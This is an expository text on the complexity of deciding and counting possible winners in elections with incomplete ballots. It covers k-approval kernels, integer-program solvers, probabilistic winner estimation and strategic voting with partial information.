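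Trying both orders of every pair of candidates that a ballot leaves open takes 2^u cases for u open pairs. Betzler's *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Voting Problems* (2010) gives a faster algorithm for k-approval. Whenever a ballot leaves open at least two of the pairs among three candidates, the algorithm tries every order of the three that the ballot allows. There are six such orders if all three pairs are open and three if only two are, so each open pair multiplies the number of cases by at most the cube root of 6, about 1.82. When no such triple remains, the candidates in each open pair must be neighbours on their ballot, and the algorithm can settle all these pairs at once with a network flow computation. With 30 open pairs, this reduces the number of cases from about a billion to about 60 million.

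A kernel is an instance that has the same answer as the original, can be computed from it in polynomial time, and has size bounded by a function of the parameter p alone. Every fixed-parameter tractable problem has kernels. Such a problem can be solved in f(p) × n^d steps, where n is the input size and d is a constant. If n is larger than f(p), this is fewer than n^(d+1) steps, so we can solve the instance in polynomial time and output a tiny one with the same answer. If n is at most f(p), the instance is already a kernel. Because f(p) can be extremely large, researchers look for polynomial kernels, whose size is at most some constant power of the parameter.

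### Few candidates

Toby Walsh showed in 2007 that the problem takes polynomial time when the number of candidates m is fixed. Under k-approval, an algorithm can go through the ballots one at a time and keep a list of every combination of scores the candidates could have so far. For each ballot, it adds every feasible approval set to every entry in the list and removes duplicates. At the end, candidate c is a possible winner exactly when c wins in some entry.

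With n voters, each score is between 0 and n, so the list has at most (n + 1)^m entries, where m is the number of candidates. This bound is polynomial in n for a fixed m, but it grows exponentially with m. With 100 voters, it is about 10^10 entries for five candidates and 10^20 for ten.

Betzler and colleagues removed m from the exponent by grouping identical ballots. They wrote the election as an integer program, a list of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Each variable counts the ballots of one kind that the solution completes in one particular way. Under k-approval, each kind of ballot needs only one variable for each feasible approval set.

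Suppose we make 1,000 copies of every ballot in the earlier five-vote election. Candidate c then has 2,000 points, and each rival has 1,000 and can gain at most 1,000 more if c is to be a co-winner. The 2,000 partial votes are identical. Let x of them approve {a, b}, y approve {a, d} and z approve {d, e}. The program requires x + y + z = 2,000, x + y ≤ 1,000 so that a does not beat c, and y + z ≤ 1,000 so that d does not beat c. Adding the two inequalities gives x + 2y + z ≤ 2,000, so y must be 0, and x and z must both be 1,000. With a million copies of each ballot, the program would still have three variables, but larger numbers.

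Hendrik Lenstra's algorithm for deciding whether an integer program has a solution is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of variables. With m candidates, there are fewer than 2^(m(m−1)) kinds of partial vote, and each has at most m! completions, so the number of variables is bounded by a function of m alone. The possible-winner problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates under every positional scoring rule. The bound is of little practical use because it allows about 126 million variables for five candidates. Betzler and colleagues leave replacing the integer program with a more practical method to future work.

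The result also means that a kernel exists whose size depends only on m. *Kernelization Complexity of Possible Winner and Coalitional Manipulation Problems in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2014) shows that the kernel's size cannot be polynomial in m for Borda, maximin, Copeland, Bucklin and some other rules, unless coNP is contained in NP/poly. Most complexity theorists think this containment very unlikely. It would mean that every problem whose no answers have quickly checkable proofs also has such proofs for its yes answers, provided the checker receives some fixed advice for each input length.

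Their proof for Borda starts from the set cover problem, which asks whether some q sets from a given collection together include every element. Each element becomes a candidate and each set a partial vote, so an instance with r elements needs only 2r + 3 candidates, however many sets there are. The ballot for a set ranks a rival d above the set's members, but another rival w can go anywhere from above d to below the members. Placing w above d instead of below the members moves d and every member down one place, so each loses a point.

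The complete votes set the scores so that c can win only if d loses a point on at least q ballots and every element's candidate loses at least one point. They also leave w room to go to the top on at most q ballots. So c can win exactly when some q sets together include every element. Earlier work had shown that, under the same assumption, set cover has no polynomial kernel in the number of elements and q, and the translation extends this result to the election problem.

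The theorem requires a long run of positions in which each score is lower than the one before, so its proof does not cover k-approval, where moving w changes the score of at most one other candidate. For k-approval, Dey and colleagues cite a result by Betzler with a different parameter, the number of partial votes together with k.

### Few partial votes

Complete votes only add a fixed number of points to each candidate, so the natural parameter for the case of few voters is the number of partial votes, t.

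With one partial vote, the problem can be solved with little more than counting. We place c as high as possible, which fixes each rival's maximum partial score. If any maximum is negative, c cannot win. Otherwise, we call a rival barred if her maximum is zero, since neither she nor anyone ranked below her can then get a point. Candidate c is a possible winner exactly when at least k candidates are neither barred nor ranked below a barred rival. These must include c if the vote can give her a point.

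In Betzler's ten-candidate example, the ballot cannot give c a point under 3-approval. If only a is barred, the voter cannot approve anyone ranked below a either. That leaves c, e, f, g and y, and c can win if the voter approves {e, f, g}. If e is also barred, only g remains, because f, y and c are all ranked below e. The voter then cannot approve three candidates, so c cannot win.

The problem is NP-complete even with only two partial votes and no complete ones, if k is part of the input. Betzler and colleagues prove this by reduction from the Independent Set problem, which asks whether a graph has h vertices of which no two share an edge. In their election, both ballots rank c first, so c has two points and wins alone exactly when no rival is approved on both ballots.

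There is one candidate for each vertex. Every two vertices share one pair candidate if no edge joins them, and each has its own candidate for that pair if an edge does. The remaining candidates are dummies.

The first ballot ranks the dummies after c, then the vertex candidates in an open order, then the pair candidates. We choose k so that this ballot approves exactly h vertex candidates. Those h candidates must therefore go unapproved on the second ballot, which puts the dummies last and ranks each vertex candidate above all her pair candidates. A vertex candidate can go unapproved there only if all her pair candidates do too. The second ballot has enough unapproved positions for all of them only if every two of the h candidates share a pair candidate, which means that no edge joins any two of the chosen vertices.

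For a ring of six vertices and h = 2, there are 21 pair candidates, one for each of the 15 pairs of vertices and a second for each of the six pairs that share an edge. With c, six vertex candidates and 14 dummies, the election has 42 candidates, and k is 17. The first ballot approves c, the dummies and two vertex candidates. The second ballot leaves 25 candidates unapproved, and the dummies take 14 of these places, which leaves 11. The two vertex candidates need two places, and each forces five pair candidates to be unapproved as well. If the two vertices are neighbours, they have no pair candidate in common and need 12 places, so one of the vertex candidates stays approved on both ballots and c does not win alone. If they are not neighbours, they share a pair candidate and need only 11 places, so c wins.

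To extend the proof to any larger number of partial votes, Betzler adds ballots that each put k new candidates at the top. These candidates get one point each, so they cannot stop c from winning. A fixed-parameter algorithm in t alone would solve elections with two partial votes in polynomial time, so none exists unless P = NP. The problem is also NP-hard under Borda with three partial and three complete votes.

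### Few votes and few unapproved places

In the two-vote proof, the numbers of approved and unapproved candidates both grow with the graph. Betzler studied the case where t and one of these numbers are both small. The problem is easier when the small number is z = m − k, the number of candidates each ballot leaves unapproved.

Once c is placed as high as possible in every partial vote, some rivals must go unapproved in at least one of them for c to win. The t partial votes have z unapproved places each, so c cannot win if more than tz rivals need one. The other candidates matter only on ballots that rank them below one of these rivals, because they must go unapproved whenever she does. A rival who can reach an unapproved place has fewer than z candidates below her, so fewer than tz² of the other candidates matter on each ballot. Any of them can be approved or unapproved any number of times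 without stopping c from winning, so their identities do not matter and the same tz² stand-ins can represent them on every ballot.

When each of t voters leaves z candidates unapproved, the problem has a polynomial kernel with at most tz² + tz + 1 candidates. With five voters and three unapproved candidates each, an election with thousands of candidates can be reduced to an equivalent one with at most 61.

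Betzler also gives a direct algorithm. For z = 2, it goes through the partial votes and records how many more unapproved places each of these rivals needs. The count for a rival who needs d places in total can take d + 1 values, which is at most 2^d. Together the rivals need at most 2t places, so there are at most 4^t possible records at each stage, or about a million for ten partial votes, however many candidates there are. For larger z, the corresponding factor is 2^(tz) × (tz)^z.

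### Few votes and few approvals

The other case is a small committee that picks a few people from a long list. Betzler's example is the 2009 Nobel Peace Prize, for which five committee members could choose up to three winners from about 200 candidates. If each member approved three, and none had yet expressed a preference, there would be about 3.9 × 10^30 ways for the committee to vote.

The earlier argument does not work here. The partial votes award only tk points, but any number of candidates may be able to receive them, and no particular rival has to. Betzler shows that we can discard candidates when enough equally good ones remain. We first rank c as high as possible in each partial vote and exclude the barred rivals, and everyone ranked below them, from the top k positions.

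Suppose there are t voters and a ballot has at least tk candidates with no one ranked above them. We can keep any tk of these and ignore the rest on that ballot. The other t − 1 ballots give out at most (t − 1)k points, so at least k of the candidates we kept get no points from them, and this ballot can safely approve k of those. If every ballot is like this, at most t²k candidates matter, which is 75 for five voters and k = 3.

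If a ballot has fewer than tk such candidates, we must also consider those with one candidate above them, then those with two, and so on up to k − 1. Among candidates with the same set of candidates above them, we again need to keep only tk, because one of those kept can always replace a discarded one.

This gives a kernel, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in t and k together, but the bound on the kernel's size grows faster than exponentially in k. With t = 5 and k = 3, a ballot could keep 14 candidates with nobody above them, 14 × 15 = 210 with one above them, and 301 × 15 = 4,515 with two. For a list of 200 nominees, this bound doesn't guarantee any reduction, though the rules might still remove some candidates in practice.

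For 2-approval, Betzler reduces the bound to 4t² candidates for t partial votes, which is 100 candidates for five votes. The improvement comes from looking at all the ballots together. For each ballot and each candidate who could take its first place, we look for a candidate who could take second. A maximum matching assigns different second-place candidates to as many of these cases as possible, and we can discard the second-place candidates it leaves out. Each case then either keeps all its original options for second place or has a reserved candidate who gets no other point from these ballots.

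A comparable bound is unlikely when k can grow, because Betzler proved that no polynomial kernel in t and k together exists unless coNP is contained in NP/poly. For each constant k, the general kernel is polynomial in t, but its degree rises with k. Under 3-approval, for example, the number of candidates kept on one ballot grows like t³.

The proof merges many elections into one that has a yes answer exactly when at least one of the originals does, while keeping t and k small. A polynomial kernel would then shrink the merged election to fewer bits than there were original elections. Hans Bodlaender and colleagues, together with Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam, had shown that no NP-complete problem can be compressed this way unless coNP is contained in NP/poly.

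In Betzler's construction, each original election has t partial votes and a binary code number. Each binary digit has two digit candidates, one for 0 and one for 1, and each of these can take at most t points. The merged election has 2t partial votes. Each of the last t combines one partial vote from every original election and ranks each election's candidates below the digit candidates that represent its code, so a voter can approve any of that election's candidates only by also approving all of those digit candidates.

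The first t votes select a code by giving t points to each digit candidate outside it. Additional digit candidates, who can take only one point each, ensure that all t votes select the same code. Then only candidates from the election with that code can get points from the last t votes without beating c, so c can win exactly when at least one of the original elections has a yes answer.

The new k grows only logarithmically with the number of elections merged. Merging 1,000 elections requires k = 34, and merging a million requires k = 64. If there are so many elections that even this k would be too large, a polynomial kernel would give an algorithm fast enough to solve each one separately.

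## How is the problem solved in practice, and can the chance of winning be computed?

Most algorithms with guaranteed running times for small elections are too slow to use. It is more practical to write the question as an integer program and solve it with general-purpose software.

### An integer program for k-approval

For each voter v and candidate a, the program has a variable x(v, a) that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means that v approves a. It has three kinds of constraint:

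- For each voter v, the variables x(v, a) add up to k over all candidates a, so v approves exactly k candidates.
- Whenever v's ballot ranks a above b, x(v, a) ≥ x(v, b), so v cannot approve b without approving a.
- For each rival w, the sum of x(v, w) over all voters is at most the sum of x(v, c), so w does not finish ahead of c.

The constraints on each voter allow exactly the approval sets that are feasible for that voter's ballot. Every solution therefore gives a completion in which c is a co-winner, and every such completion gives a solution. For c to win alone, each rival's total must be at least one less than c's.

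The program has exactly two solutions for the earlier five-vote election, and in each, one of the partial votes approves {a, b} and the other approves {d, e}.

The program is hard to solve only because its variables must be whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, a computer could solve it in polynomial time, but the answer would often be wrong. In the election that Xia and Conitzer build from a logical formula, for example, we can give half a point each to x and ¬x on the variable vote for x, half a point to each of the top four candidates on every chain vote, and a third of a point to each of the three copies on every clause vote. No literal, copy or link then gains more than one point, so c wins whether or not the formula can be true.

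Solvers still usually start from the fractional version. If a variable has a fractional value in the solution, they set it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, solve the fractional version of each, and repeat, dropping any branch whose fractional version has no solution. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

Chakraborty and colleagues use one program for all scoring rules, with a variable for each voter, candidate and place in the ranking. For 10,000 voters and 25 candidates, that is 6.25 million variables, compared with 250,000 in the program above. They found that their programs were often too large to load and too slow to solve, so they looked for ways to avoid the solver.

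### Settling most candidates without the solver

Their method finds all the possible winners of an election in three phases. The first phase uses only score bounds. It computes the maximum score each candidate can reach, and any candidate with the largest maximum is a possible winner, because no one can outscore her in a completion where she reaches it. The phase also discards candidates who fail the average-score check described earlier and those who trail the same rival in every completion, which it can test with the necessary-winner algorithm.

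For each remaining candidate, the second phase tries to build one completion in which she wins. It goes through the ballots one at a time, gives her a point wherever possible, and places the other candidates so that the current leaders gain as few points as possible. If she wins under this completion, she is a possible winner. Otherwise she may still be one, and the third phase passes her case to the solver.

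In the five-vote election, each rival can reach three points, so the first phase accepts all four. Candidate c can reach two, which is exactly the average score, and no single rival beats her in every completion, so the first phase cannot decide whether she can win. In the second phase, all four rivals start with one point, so there is no obvious choice for the first partial vote. If the method picks {a, d} for that vote, c loses no matter which candidates the second vote approves, and the method then needs the solver to find that c can win.

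Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on 2-approval and Borda with three kinds of artificial election. To create partial chains and partitioned ballots, they first generated complete rankings from the Mallows model, which starts from a reference ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs of candidates they reverse. Here, each reversed pair halved the probability. The voters formed three equal groups, each with its own random reference ranking. The researchers then either removed a random number of candidates from each ranking to make a partial chain, or divided its candidates into a random number of groups and erased the order within each.

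The third kind came from their own repeated selection model, which produces more general partial votes. It picks candidates one at a time, favouring those near the top of a reference ranking, and chooses at random whether to rank each picked candidate above each one not yet picked. It then adds any preferences that follow by transitivity.

Some elections had 25 candidates and 10 to 10,000 voters, and the others had 10,000 voters and 5 to 25 candidates. The table shows how the method determined the candidates' status under 2-approval.

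| Ballots | Score bounds | Building one completion | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial chains | 22.9% | 77.0% | 0.1% |
| Partitioned ballots | 98.3% | 1.7% | none |
| Repeated selection model | 63.4% | 33.1% | 3.5% |

Few candidates needed the solver, but an election needs it if even one candidate does. In the tests that varied the number of voters, 13 of the 75 elections needed it under 2-approval, for at most three candidates each. All 13 finished in under 148 seconds, with a median of about 8.5 seconds. In the tests that varied the number of candidates, nine of 75 needed it, and none reached the 2,000-second limit.

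Borda was harder for the solver, which ran out of time on six of the nine elections that needed it when the number of voters varied, and on all four when the number of candidates varied. NP-completeness does not fully explain this difference, since the problem is NP-complete under both rules.

For partitioned ballots under 2-approval, Chakraborty and colleagues also implemented Kenig's polynomial-time flow algorithm. Their own method was faster and never needed the solver in the 30 elections they compared. They also tested their method on two sets of real preferences. One has the ratings that 5,456 people gave to up to 24 categories of travel attraction in Europe, and the other has 228 people's choices between pairs of eight desserts. The first two phases found all the possible winners in both sets in under 23 seconds.

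### What the tests leave out

These results are consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns only the worst case. In the elections used in the hardness proofs, most rivals can take exactly one more point, and a single misplaced approval makes c lose. In a random election with thousands of voters, a candidate usually either is far from winning, which the score bounds can detect, or has so much room that a simple method finds a winning completion. Partial chains can encode hard problems, but the random ones here almost never did.

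The tests give little evidence about other kinds of election. Chakraborty and colleagues tested no k-approval rule with k above 2, although their program covers all of them. They used at most 25 candidates in the possible-winner tests, because larger numbers were infeasible for the harder rules. The small two-clause formula in the earlier hardness proof already needs 45. Results for 10,000 voters and 25 candidates may not carry over to a committee with five voters and 200 nominees. The artificial elections also didn't include ballots that all leave out the same late candidates, and the real data came from ratings and a survey, not from elections.

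Integer programs also help with other questions about incomplete ballots. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) uses them to compute the best questioning strategy in hindsight when voters reveal their rankings from the top down. The goal is to certify a winner whose lowest possible score is at least as high as any other candidate's highest possible score.

### How many completions make c win?

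A possible winner may be very unlikely to win. In the five-vote election, c is a co-winner in two of the 36 completions, so her chance is 1 in 18, or about 5.6%, if all completions are equally likely. If each of the two voters instead chose at random among the three feasible approval sets, her chance would be 2 in 9, or about 22%. The chances differ because four of each ballot's six completions give the same set, {a, d}.

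Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010), in *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination*, treat all completions as equally likely, which they consider the best guess when nothing else is known. The chance that c wins is then the number of completions in which c wins divided by the total number of completions.

A counting problem is to find how many solutions exist. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of the problems in NP, such as counting the variable settings that make a formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. It would also give one for every problem in NP, because a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero.

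Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose there are equally many workers and jobs, and each worker can do some of the jobs. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job that she can do. A flow algorithm can find one quickly, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting perfect matchings is #P-complete (in #P and #P-hard).

Bachrach and colleagues use this to prove that counting winning completions is #P-hard even under plurality, where deciding whether one exists is easy. Every worker and every job becomes a candidate. For each job that a worker can do, one partial vote has the worker and the job in the top two places and leaves their order open. Let d be the largest number of jobs that any worker can do. The complete votes give d points to c, d − 2 to each job, and d − j to each worker who can do j jobs.

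For c to win alone, every other candidate must have at most d − 1 points. A worker who can do j jobs appears in j partial votes, so she must lose at least one of them to a job, and each job can win at most one. Since there are equally many workers and jobs, every worker loses exactly one vote, each to a different job. The completions in which c wins alone therefore correspond one to one with the perfect matchings. If two workers can each do the same two jobs, there are four partial votes and 16 completions, and c wins alone in two of them.

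Each partial vote in this proof has only one undetermined pair. The padding from the earlier hardness proof, here with k − 1 new candidates per ballot, extends the result to k-approval if d is at least 2. Computing c's chance of winning is therefore hard with one undetermined pair per ballot, whereas the possible-winner question becomes hard only with four.

Counting is easier when the incomplete ballots are completely blank and k is constant. Bachrach and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that adds the candidates one at a time and records how many ballots have each combination of the top k places still empty. If it recorded only how many ballots have each place empty, it could put the same candidate in two places on one ballot. With n blank ballots, there are fewer than (n + 1)^(2^k) possible records. For ten blank ballots, this bound is 14,641 when k is 2 but about 2 × 10^33 when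 k is 5.

### When voters may stay at home

It can also be uncertain who will vote. *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2021) assumes that every voter has a complete ranking but votes only with some known probability, independently of the others.

Under plurality, the chance that c wins is easy to compute because each voter can add a point to only one candidate, which makes the candidates' scores independent. An algorithm computes the probability of each possible score for each candidate by going through her supporters one at a time. For each score s, it then multiplies the probability that c gets s points by each rival's probability of getting at most s, and adds up the products. If c, a and b have one supporter each, and each supporter votes with probability 1/2, c is a co-winner with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. A similar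 method works for veto.

Imber and Kimelfeld prove that computing this probability under k-approval is #P-hard for every fixed k above 1. They reduce from counting the matchings in a graph, which Valiant showed to be #P-hard in 1979. A matching is any set of edges, including the empty set, in which no two edges share a vertex.

Each vertex becomes a candidate. Each edge becomes a voter who votes with probability 1/2 and approves the two vertices at its ends. One more voter always votes and approves c and a dummy candidate. If k is more than 2, each voter also approves k − 2 extra candidates whom nobody else approves. Candidate c always has exactly one point, so c is a co-winner exactly when no vertex has more than one, which means that the edges whose voters turn up form a matching. With e edges, there are 2^e equally likely sets of voters, so the number of matchings is 2^e times c's chance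 of winning.

The proof relies on one voter now being able to raise two candidates' scores at once, so the scores are no longer independent. The two graphs from the earlier coloured-graph proof, a ring of six vertices and a pair of triangles, again serve as the example. Every vertex candidate has two potential supporters in both graphs, so its score has the same distribution in the two elections. But the ring has 18 matchings and the triangles have 16, so c's chance of winning is 18/64, or about 28%, with the ring and 16/64, or 25%, with the triangles. Multiplying the separate probabilities, as under plurality, would give about 18% for both.

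With random turnout, it is easy to decide whether c has any chance of winning under k-approval. We count only the votes of those who approve c and those who are certain to vote. If c does not win then, c cannot win with any turnout. The same question comes up in controlling an election by adding voters, when there is no limit on how many can be added.

The chance of winning also becomes easier to compute when there are few candidates. *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* (Hazon, Aumann and colleagues, 2012) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a constant number of candidates when each voter has a list of possible rankings with a probability for each. For k-approval, the earlier algorithm for few candidates also works if we attach a probability to each combination of scores.

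### Estimating the chance by sampling

For most purposes an estimate is enough. Bachrach and colleagues draw random completions and count how often c wins. Drawing completions uniformly is not trivial, but Huber's 2006 method does it in polynomial time for any partial vote. With ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, the estimate is within ε of the true chance with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 18,445 samples, regardless of the number of voters and candidates. Sampling works for every voting rule whose winners a computer can find quickly.

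If c wins in at least one sampled completion, she is a possible winner. If she never wins, her winning may be impossible or only very unlikely, and sampling cannot distinguish the two cases. With 1,000 copies of every ballot in the five-vote election, c can be a co-winner only if the partial votes split evenly between {a, b} and {d, e}. If all completions are equally likely, the probability of this is about 10^−956, because a and d typically each get a point from about five-sixths of the partial votes, which puts them far ahead of c.

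An estimate of a small chance is more useful if its error is small relative to the chance itself, for example within 10% of the true value. Kenig and Kimelfeld (2019) point out in *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections* that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can estimate c's chance of winning this accurately. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the true chance is zero, so the algorithm would also solve the possible-winner problem.

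Kenig and Kimelfeld show that an efficient estimate of this kind does exist for c's chance of losing. Deciding whether this chance is zero is the necessary-winner problem, which is easy. Candidate c loses if at least one rival beats her, and the chance that a particular rival w does so is easy to compute by going through the voters and tracking the probability of each possible difference between w's score and c's. Imber and Kimelfeld adapt the estimation method to random turnout.

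We cannot simply add these chances, because several rivals may beat c at once. In the ring of six vertices, each rival beats c with probability 1/4, and the six chances add up to 1.5. To correct for this, Imber and Kimelfeld use a sampling technique by Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras. In one version, we pick a rival with probability proportional to her chance of beating c, and then draw a random turnout from those in which she beats c. If r rivals beat c in that turnout, we record 1/r. The average of these records, multiplied by the sum of the chances, estimates c's chance of losing. For the ring, the average should be about 0.48, and 1.5 × 0.48 is close to c's true chance of losing, which is 46/64, or 72%. Because no record is smaller than 1 divided by the number of rivals, a moderate number of samples gives a small relative error even if c almost never loses.

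Imber and Kimelfeld leave open whether c's chance of winning under k-approval can be estimated similarly when turnout is random and k is above 1. Kenig and Kimelfeld's argument does not rule this out, because it is easy to decide whether that chance is zero.

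## What does the hardness imply for manipulation?

A ballot may be incomplete because nobody knows the voter's preferences, or blank because the voter has yet to decide what to write and may write whatever helps her favourite. A voter manipulates an election if she casts a ballot that differs from her true preferences to get a result she likes better. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the example of a plurality election in which ties are broken alphabetically. Voter 1 puts a first, voter 2 puts b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes sincerely, all three candidates tie and a wins, which is the result she likes least. If she puts b first, b wins.

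Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, any rule that always picks a single winner, lets every candidate win in some election and does not simply follow one voter will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that a rule might still be safe in practice if anyone who wants to manipulate it must first solve an NP-hard problem. The hardness of the possible-winner problem does not give k-approval this protection against manipulators who know all the other ballots, because they can find their best votes quickly.

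### Manipulators who know every other ballot

The coalitional manipulation problem is to decide whether a group of manipulators who know everyone else's complete ballots can fill in their own so that c wins. As Xia and Conitzer point out, this is the possible-winner problem restricted to complete and empty ballots, since an empty ballot allows every ranking. Manipulators who want to stop c from winning can do so exactly when c is not a necessary winner, which is easy to check under every positional scoring rule.

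Manipulation is the special case of the possible-winner problem in which every ballot is either complete or empty, so if manipulation is hard under some rule, the possible-winner problem is hard too. Under Borda, for example, manipulation is NP-complete with two manipulators, so the possible-winner problem is NP-complete even if all ballots are complete except two empty ones. Hardness does not necessarily carry over in the other direction, because a hardness proof for the possible-winner problem may need partly filled ballots. The two problems also differ in parameterized complexity. In *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, Dey (2016) finds that, for several common rules, coalitional manipulation has a kernel of polynomial size in the number of candidates, whereas the possible-winner problem almost certainly has none.

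Under k-approval with unweighted votes, coalitional manipulation can be solved in polynomial time for every k. A manipulator's empty ballot is a partitioned ballot with a single group, so the flow algorithm for partitioned ballots solves the problem. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) describes a simpler greedy algorithm in which each manipulator in turn approves c and the k − 1 rivals with the lowest scores so far.

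Lin gives an example under veto, which is the same as 2-approval when there are three candidates, here renamed a, b and c. After 100 voters have voted, c has 60 points, a has 65 and b has 75. Another 22 voters prefer c to a and a to b. If they vote sincerely, they all approve c and a, and a beats c by 87 points to 82. Under the greedy algorithm, the first ten approve c and a, which ties a with b at 75. The other twelve all approve c and split their second approvals equally between a and b, so c wins with 82 points to 81 each for a and b.

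We can also get the answer by counting. All ℓ manipulators approve c, which fixes c's total. Each rival then has a limit on the points she can take without defeating c. We cap this limit at ℓ, since each manipulator can give her only one point. Candidate c can win exactly when none of these limits is negative and they add up to at least ℓ(k − 1), the number of points the manipulators must give to rivals. To assign the points, we list them rival by rival and deal them to the manipulators in rotation. No manipulator receives the same rival twice, because no rival has more than ℓ points in the list. In Lin's example, a can take 16 points and b can take 6 if c is to win alone. The manipulators must give rivals exactly 22 points, so no other split works.

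Lin lists weighted manipulation, by contrast, as NP-complete under veto and under k-approval for every constant k of 2 or more. For veto, suppose there are three candidates, a, b and c, and a voter with weight K has put c last. The manipulators, whose weights add up to 2K, want c to be a co-winner. Then a and b must each be last on ballots with a total weight of at least K, so the manipulators must split into two groups of weight K. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums is a well-known NP-complete problem.

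With unweighted votes, the possible-winner problem under k-approval is therefore hard because of ballots that are partly filled in. Xia and Conitzer mention that manipulators may face such ballots because they have already answered some questions about their own preferences, which fixes part of their ballots, or because they know only part of the other voters' preferences.

### Manipulators who know only partial votes

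Dey, Misra and Narahari (2016), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, study the second situation. The manipulators know a partial vote for each of the other voters and must choose their own ballots before they learn the rest. A completion is viable if the manipulators could make c win in it once they knew it. Winning here means winning alone. Dey and colleagues define three kinds of manipulation:

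- A weak manipulation makes c win in at least one completion.
- An opportunistic manipulation makes c win in every viable completion.
- A strong manipulation makes c win in every completion.

Consider a 2-approval election with candidates a, b and c. Three complete votes approve {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, so each candidate has two points. A fourth voter has put c first but has not compared a with b, and one manipulator, who wants c to win without a tie, has yet to vote. If the fourth voter approves a, the manipulator must approve {c, b}, because approving {c, a} would leave a and c tied at four points. If the fourth voter approves b, the manipulator must approve {c, a}. Both completions are viable because the manipulator can make c win in each. Each ballot is a weak manipulation because it works in one completion, but neither works in both, so there is no opportunistic or strong manipulation.

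If we add a candidate d whom all four voters rank last, the manipulator can approve {c, d}. This ballot makes c win in both completions, so it is a strong manipulation. If another voter approves {a, d}, c can no longer win alone in the completion where the fourth voter approves a. The ballot {c, d} still makes c win in the other completion, which is now the only viable one, so it is opportunistic but not strong.

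The table shows what Dey and colleagues found for k-approval. The hardness results hold even with a single manipulator.

| Manipulation | Plurality | Veto | k-approval, constant k ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Opportunistic | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for a constant number of manipulators | coNP-hard if k ≥ 3 |
| Strong | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

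Strong manipulation is easy because c must win in every completion of the other voters' ballots. We can therefore consider the rivals one at a time, as in the necessary-winner problem, even if their worst cases occur in different completions. For each rival, we compute the largest lead g she can have over c in any completion. If there are ℓ manipulators and all of them approve c, they can safely give her up to ℓ − 1 − g points. Dey and colleagues then use a flow to check whether the manipulators can distribute their points within these limits. The counting method for complete ballots also works here.

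In the example with three candidates, a and b can each tie with c before the manipulator votes, so g is 0 and she cannot safely give either of them a point. She must give a point to one of them, so she has no strong manipulation. If there is a fourth candidate d, who trails c by three points, she can safely give the point to d.

### From possible winner to weak manipulation

Weak manipulation with ℓ manipulators is the possible-winner problem with ℓ empty ballots added, which is why it is easy under plurality and veto. Reducing possible winner to weak manipulation takes more work, because a possible-winner election may have no empty ballot to stand for the manipulator. If we add a manipulator, she can give c an extra point, which might let c win an election that c could not have won before.

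For 2-approval, Dey and colleagues cancel out this extra point. Suppose c has r rivals in the original election. They add r + 1 dummy candidates, whom every original ballot ranks last in a fixed order. For each rival, they add a complete vote that approves her and a different dummy. Each rival now has one more point, each of the first r dummies has one point, and the last dummy has none.

The manipulator's best vote approves c and the last dummy, which raises c's score by one as well. The differences between c and her rivals are then the same as in the original election in every completion. Each dummy has at most one point. If c wins the original election, she has at least one point from it and another from the manipulator, so no dummy can catch her. A weak manipulation therefore exists exactly when c is a possible winner of the original election. The original ballots gain no undetermined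 pairs, so the problem is NP-complete even with at most four undetermined pairs per ballot. For larger k, each added vote needs k − 1 dummies of its own, and the manipulator needs k − 1 unused ones.

A weak manipulation can do little to help the preferred candidate. In the earlier five-vote election, c is still a co-winner in only two of the 36 completions after the translation, so the manipulator's ballot does not improve her chances.

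Some of the results in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* follow directly from earlier ones. Each of the three problems includes ordinary coalitional manipulation as the case where all the other ballots are complete, so all three are hard under Borda with two manipulators. Weak manipulation under Borda is hard even with one, because we can treat the second manipulator as a voter whose ballot is unknown except that it puts c first. These arguments don't establish hardness for k-approval, because ordinary manipulation is easy there.

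Veto-style rules, in which each voter approves all but a constant number z of candidates, need a different construction for weak manipulation. Dey and colleagues add z dummies who, before the manipulator votes, tie with c in every completion. For c to win alone, the manipulator must leave all the dummies unapproved, so her ballot gives every original candidate one point.

### Why opportunistic manipulation needs its own proof

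Opportunistic manipulation requires one ballot that works in all viable completions, so a possible-winner reduction does not settle its complexity. Dey and colleagues instead reduce from exact cover, which asks whether q of the given three-person teams can cover all 3q people. Under 3-approval, the candidates are the 3q people plus c, d, x, y, z₁ and z₂. Each team has a partial vote that can approve its three members or replace some or all of them with candidates from y, x, z₁ and z₂. The vote ranks y above x, z₁ and z₂, so y gets a point whenever a member is replaced.

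The complete votes set the scores so that, once the manipulator has approved c, the following must hold for c to win alone:

- Each person's candidate must drop out on at least one partial vote.
- Candidates y, z₁ and z₂ can each take at most q more points, and x can take one.

Candidate d is too far behind to matter. Since y can take only q points, members can drop out on at most q ballots, and all 3q people must drop out. Candidate c can therefore win only if some q teams together include each person exactly once.

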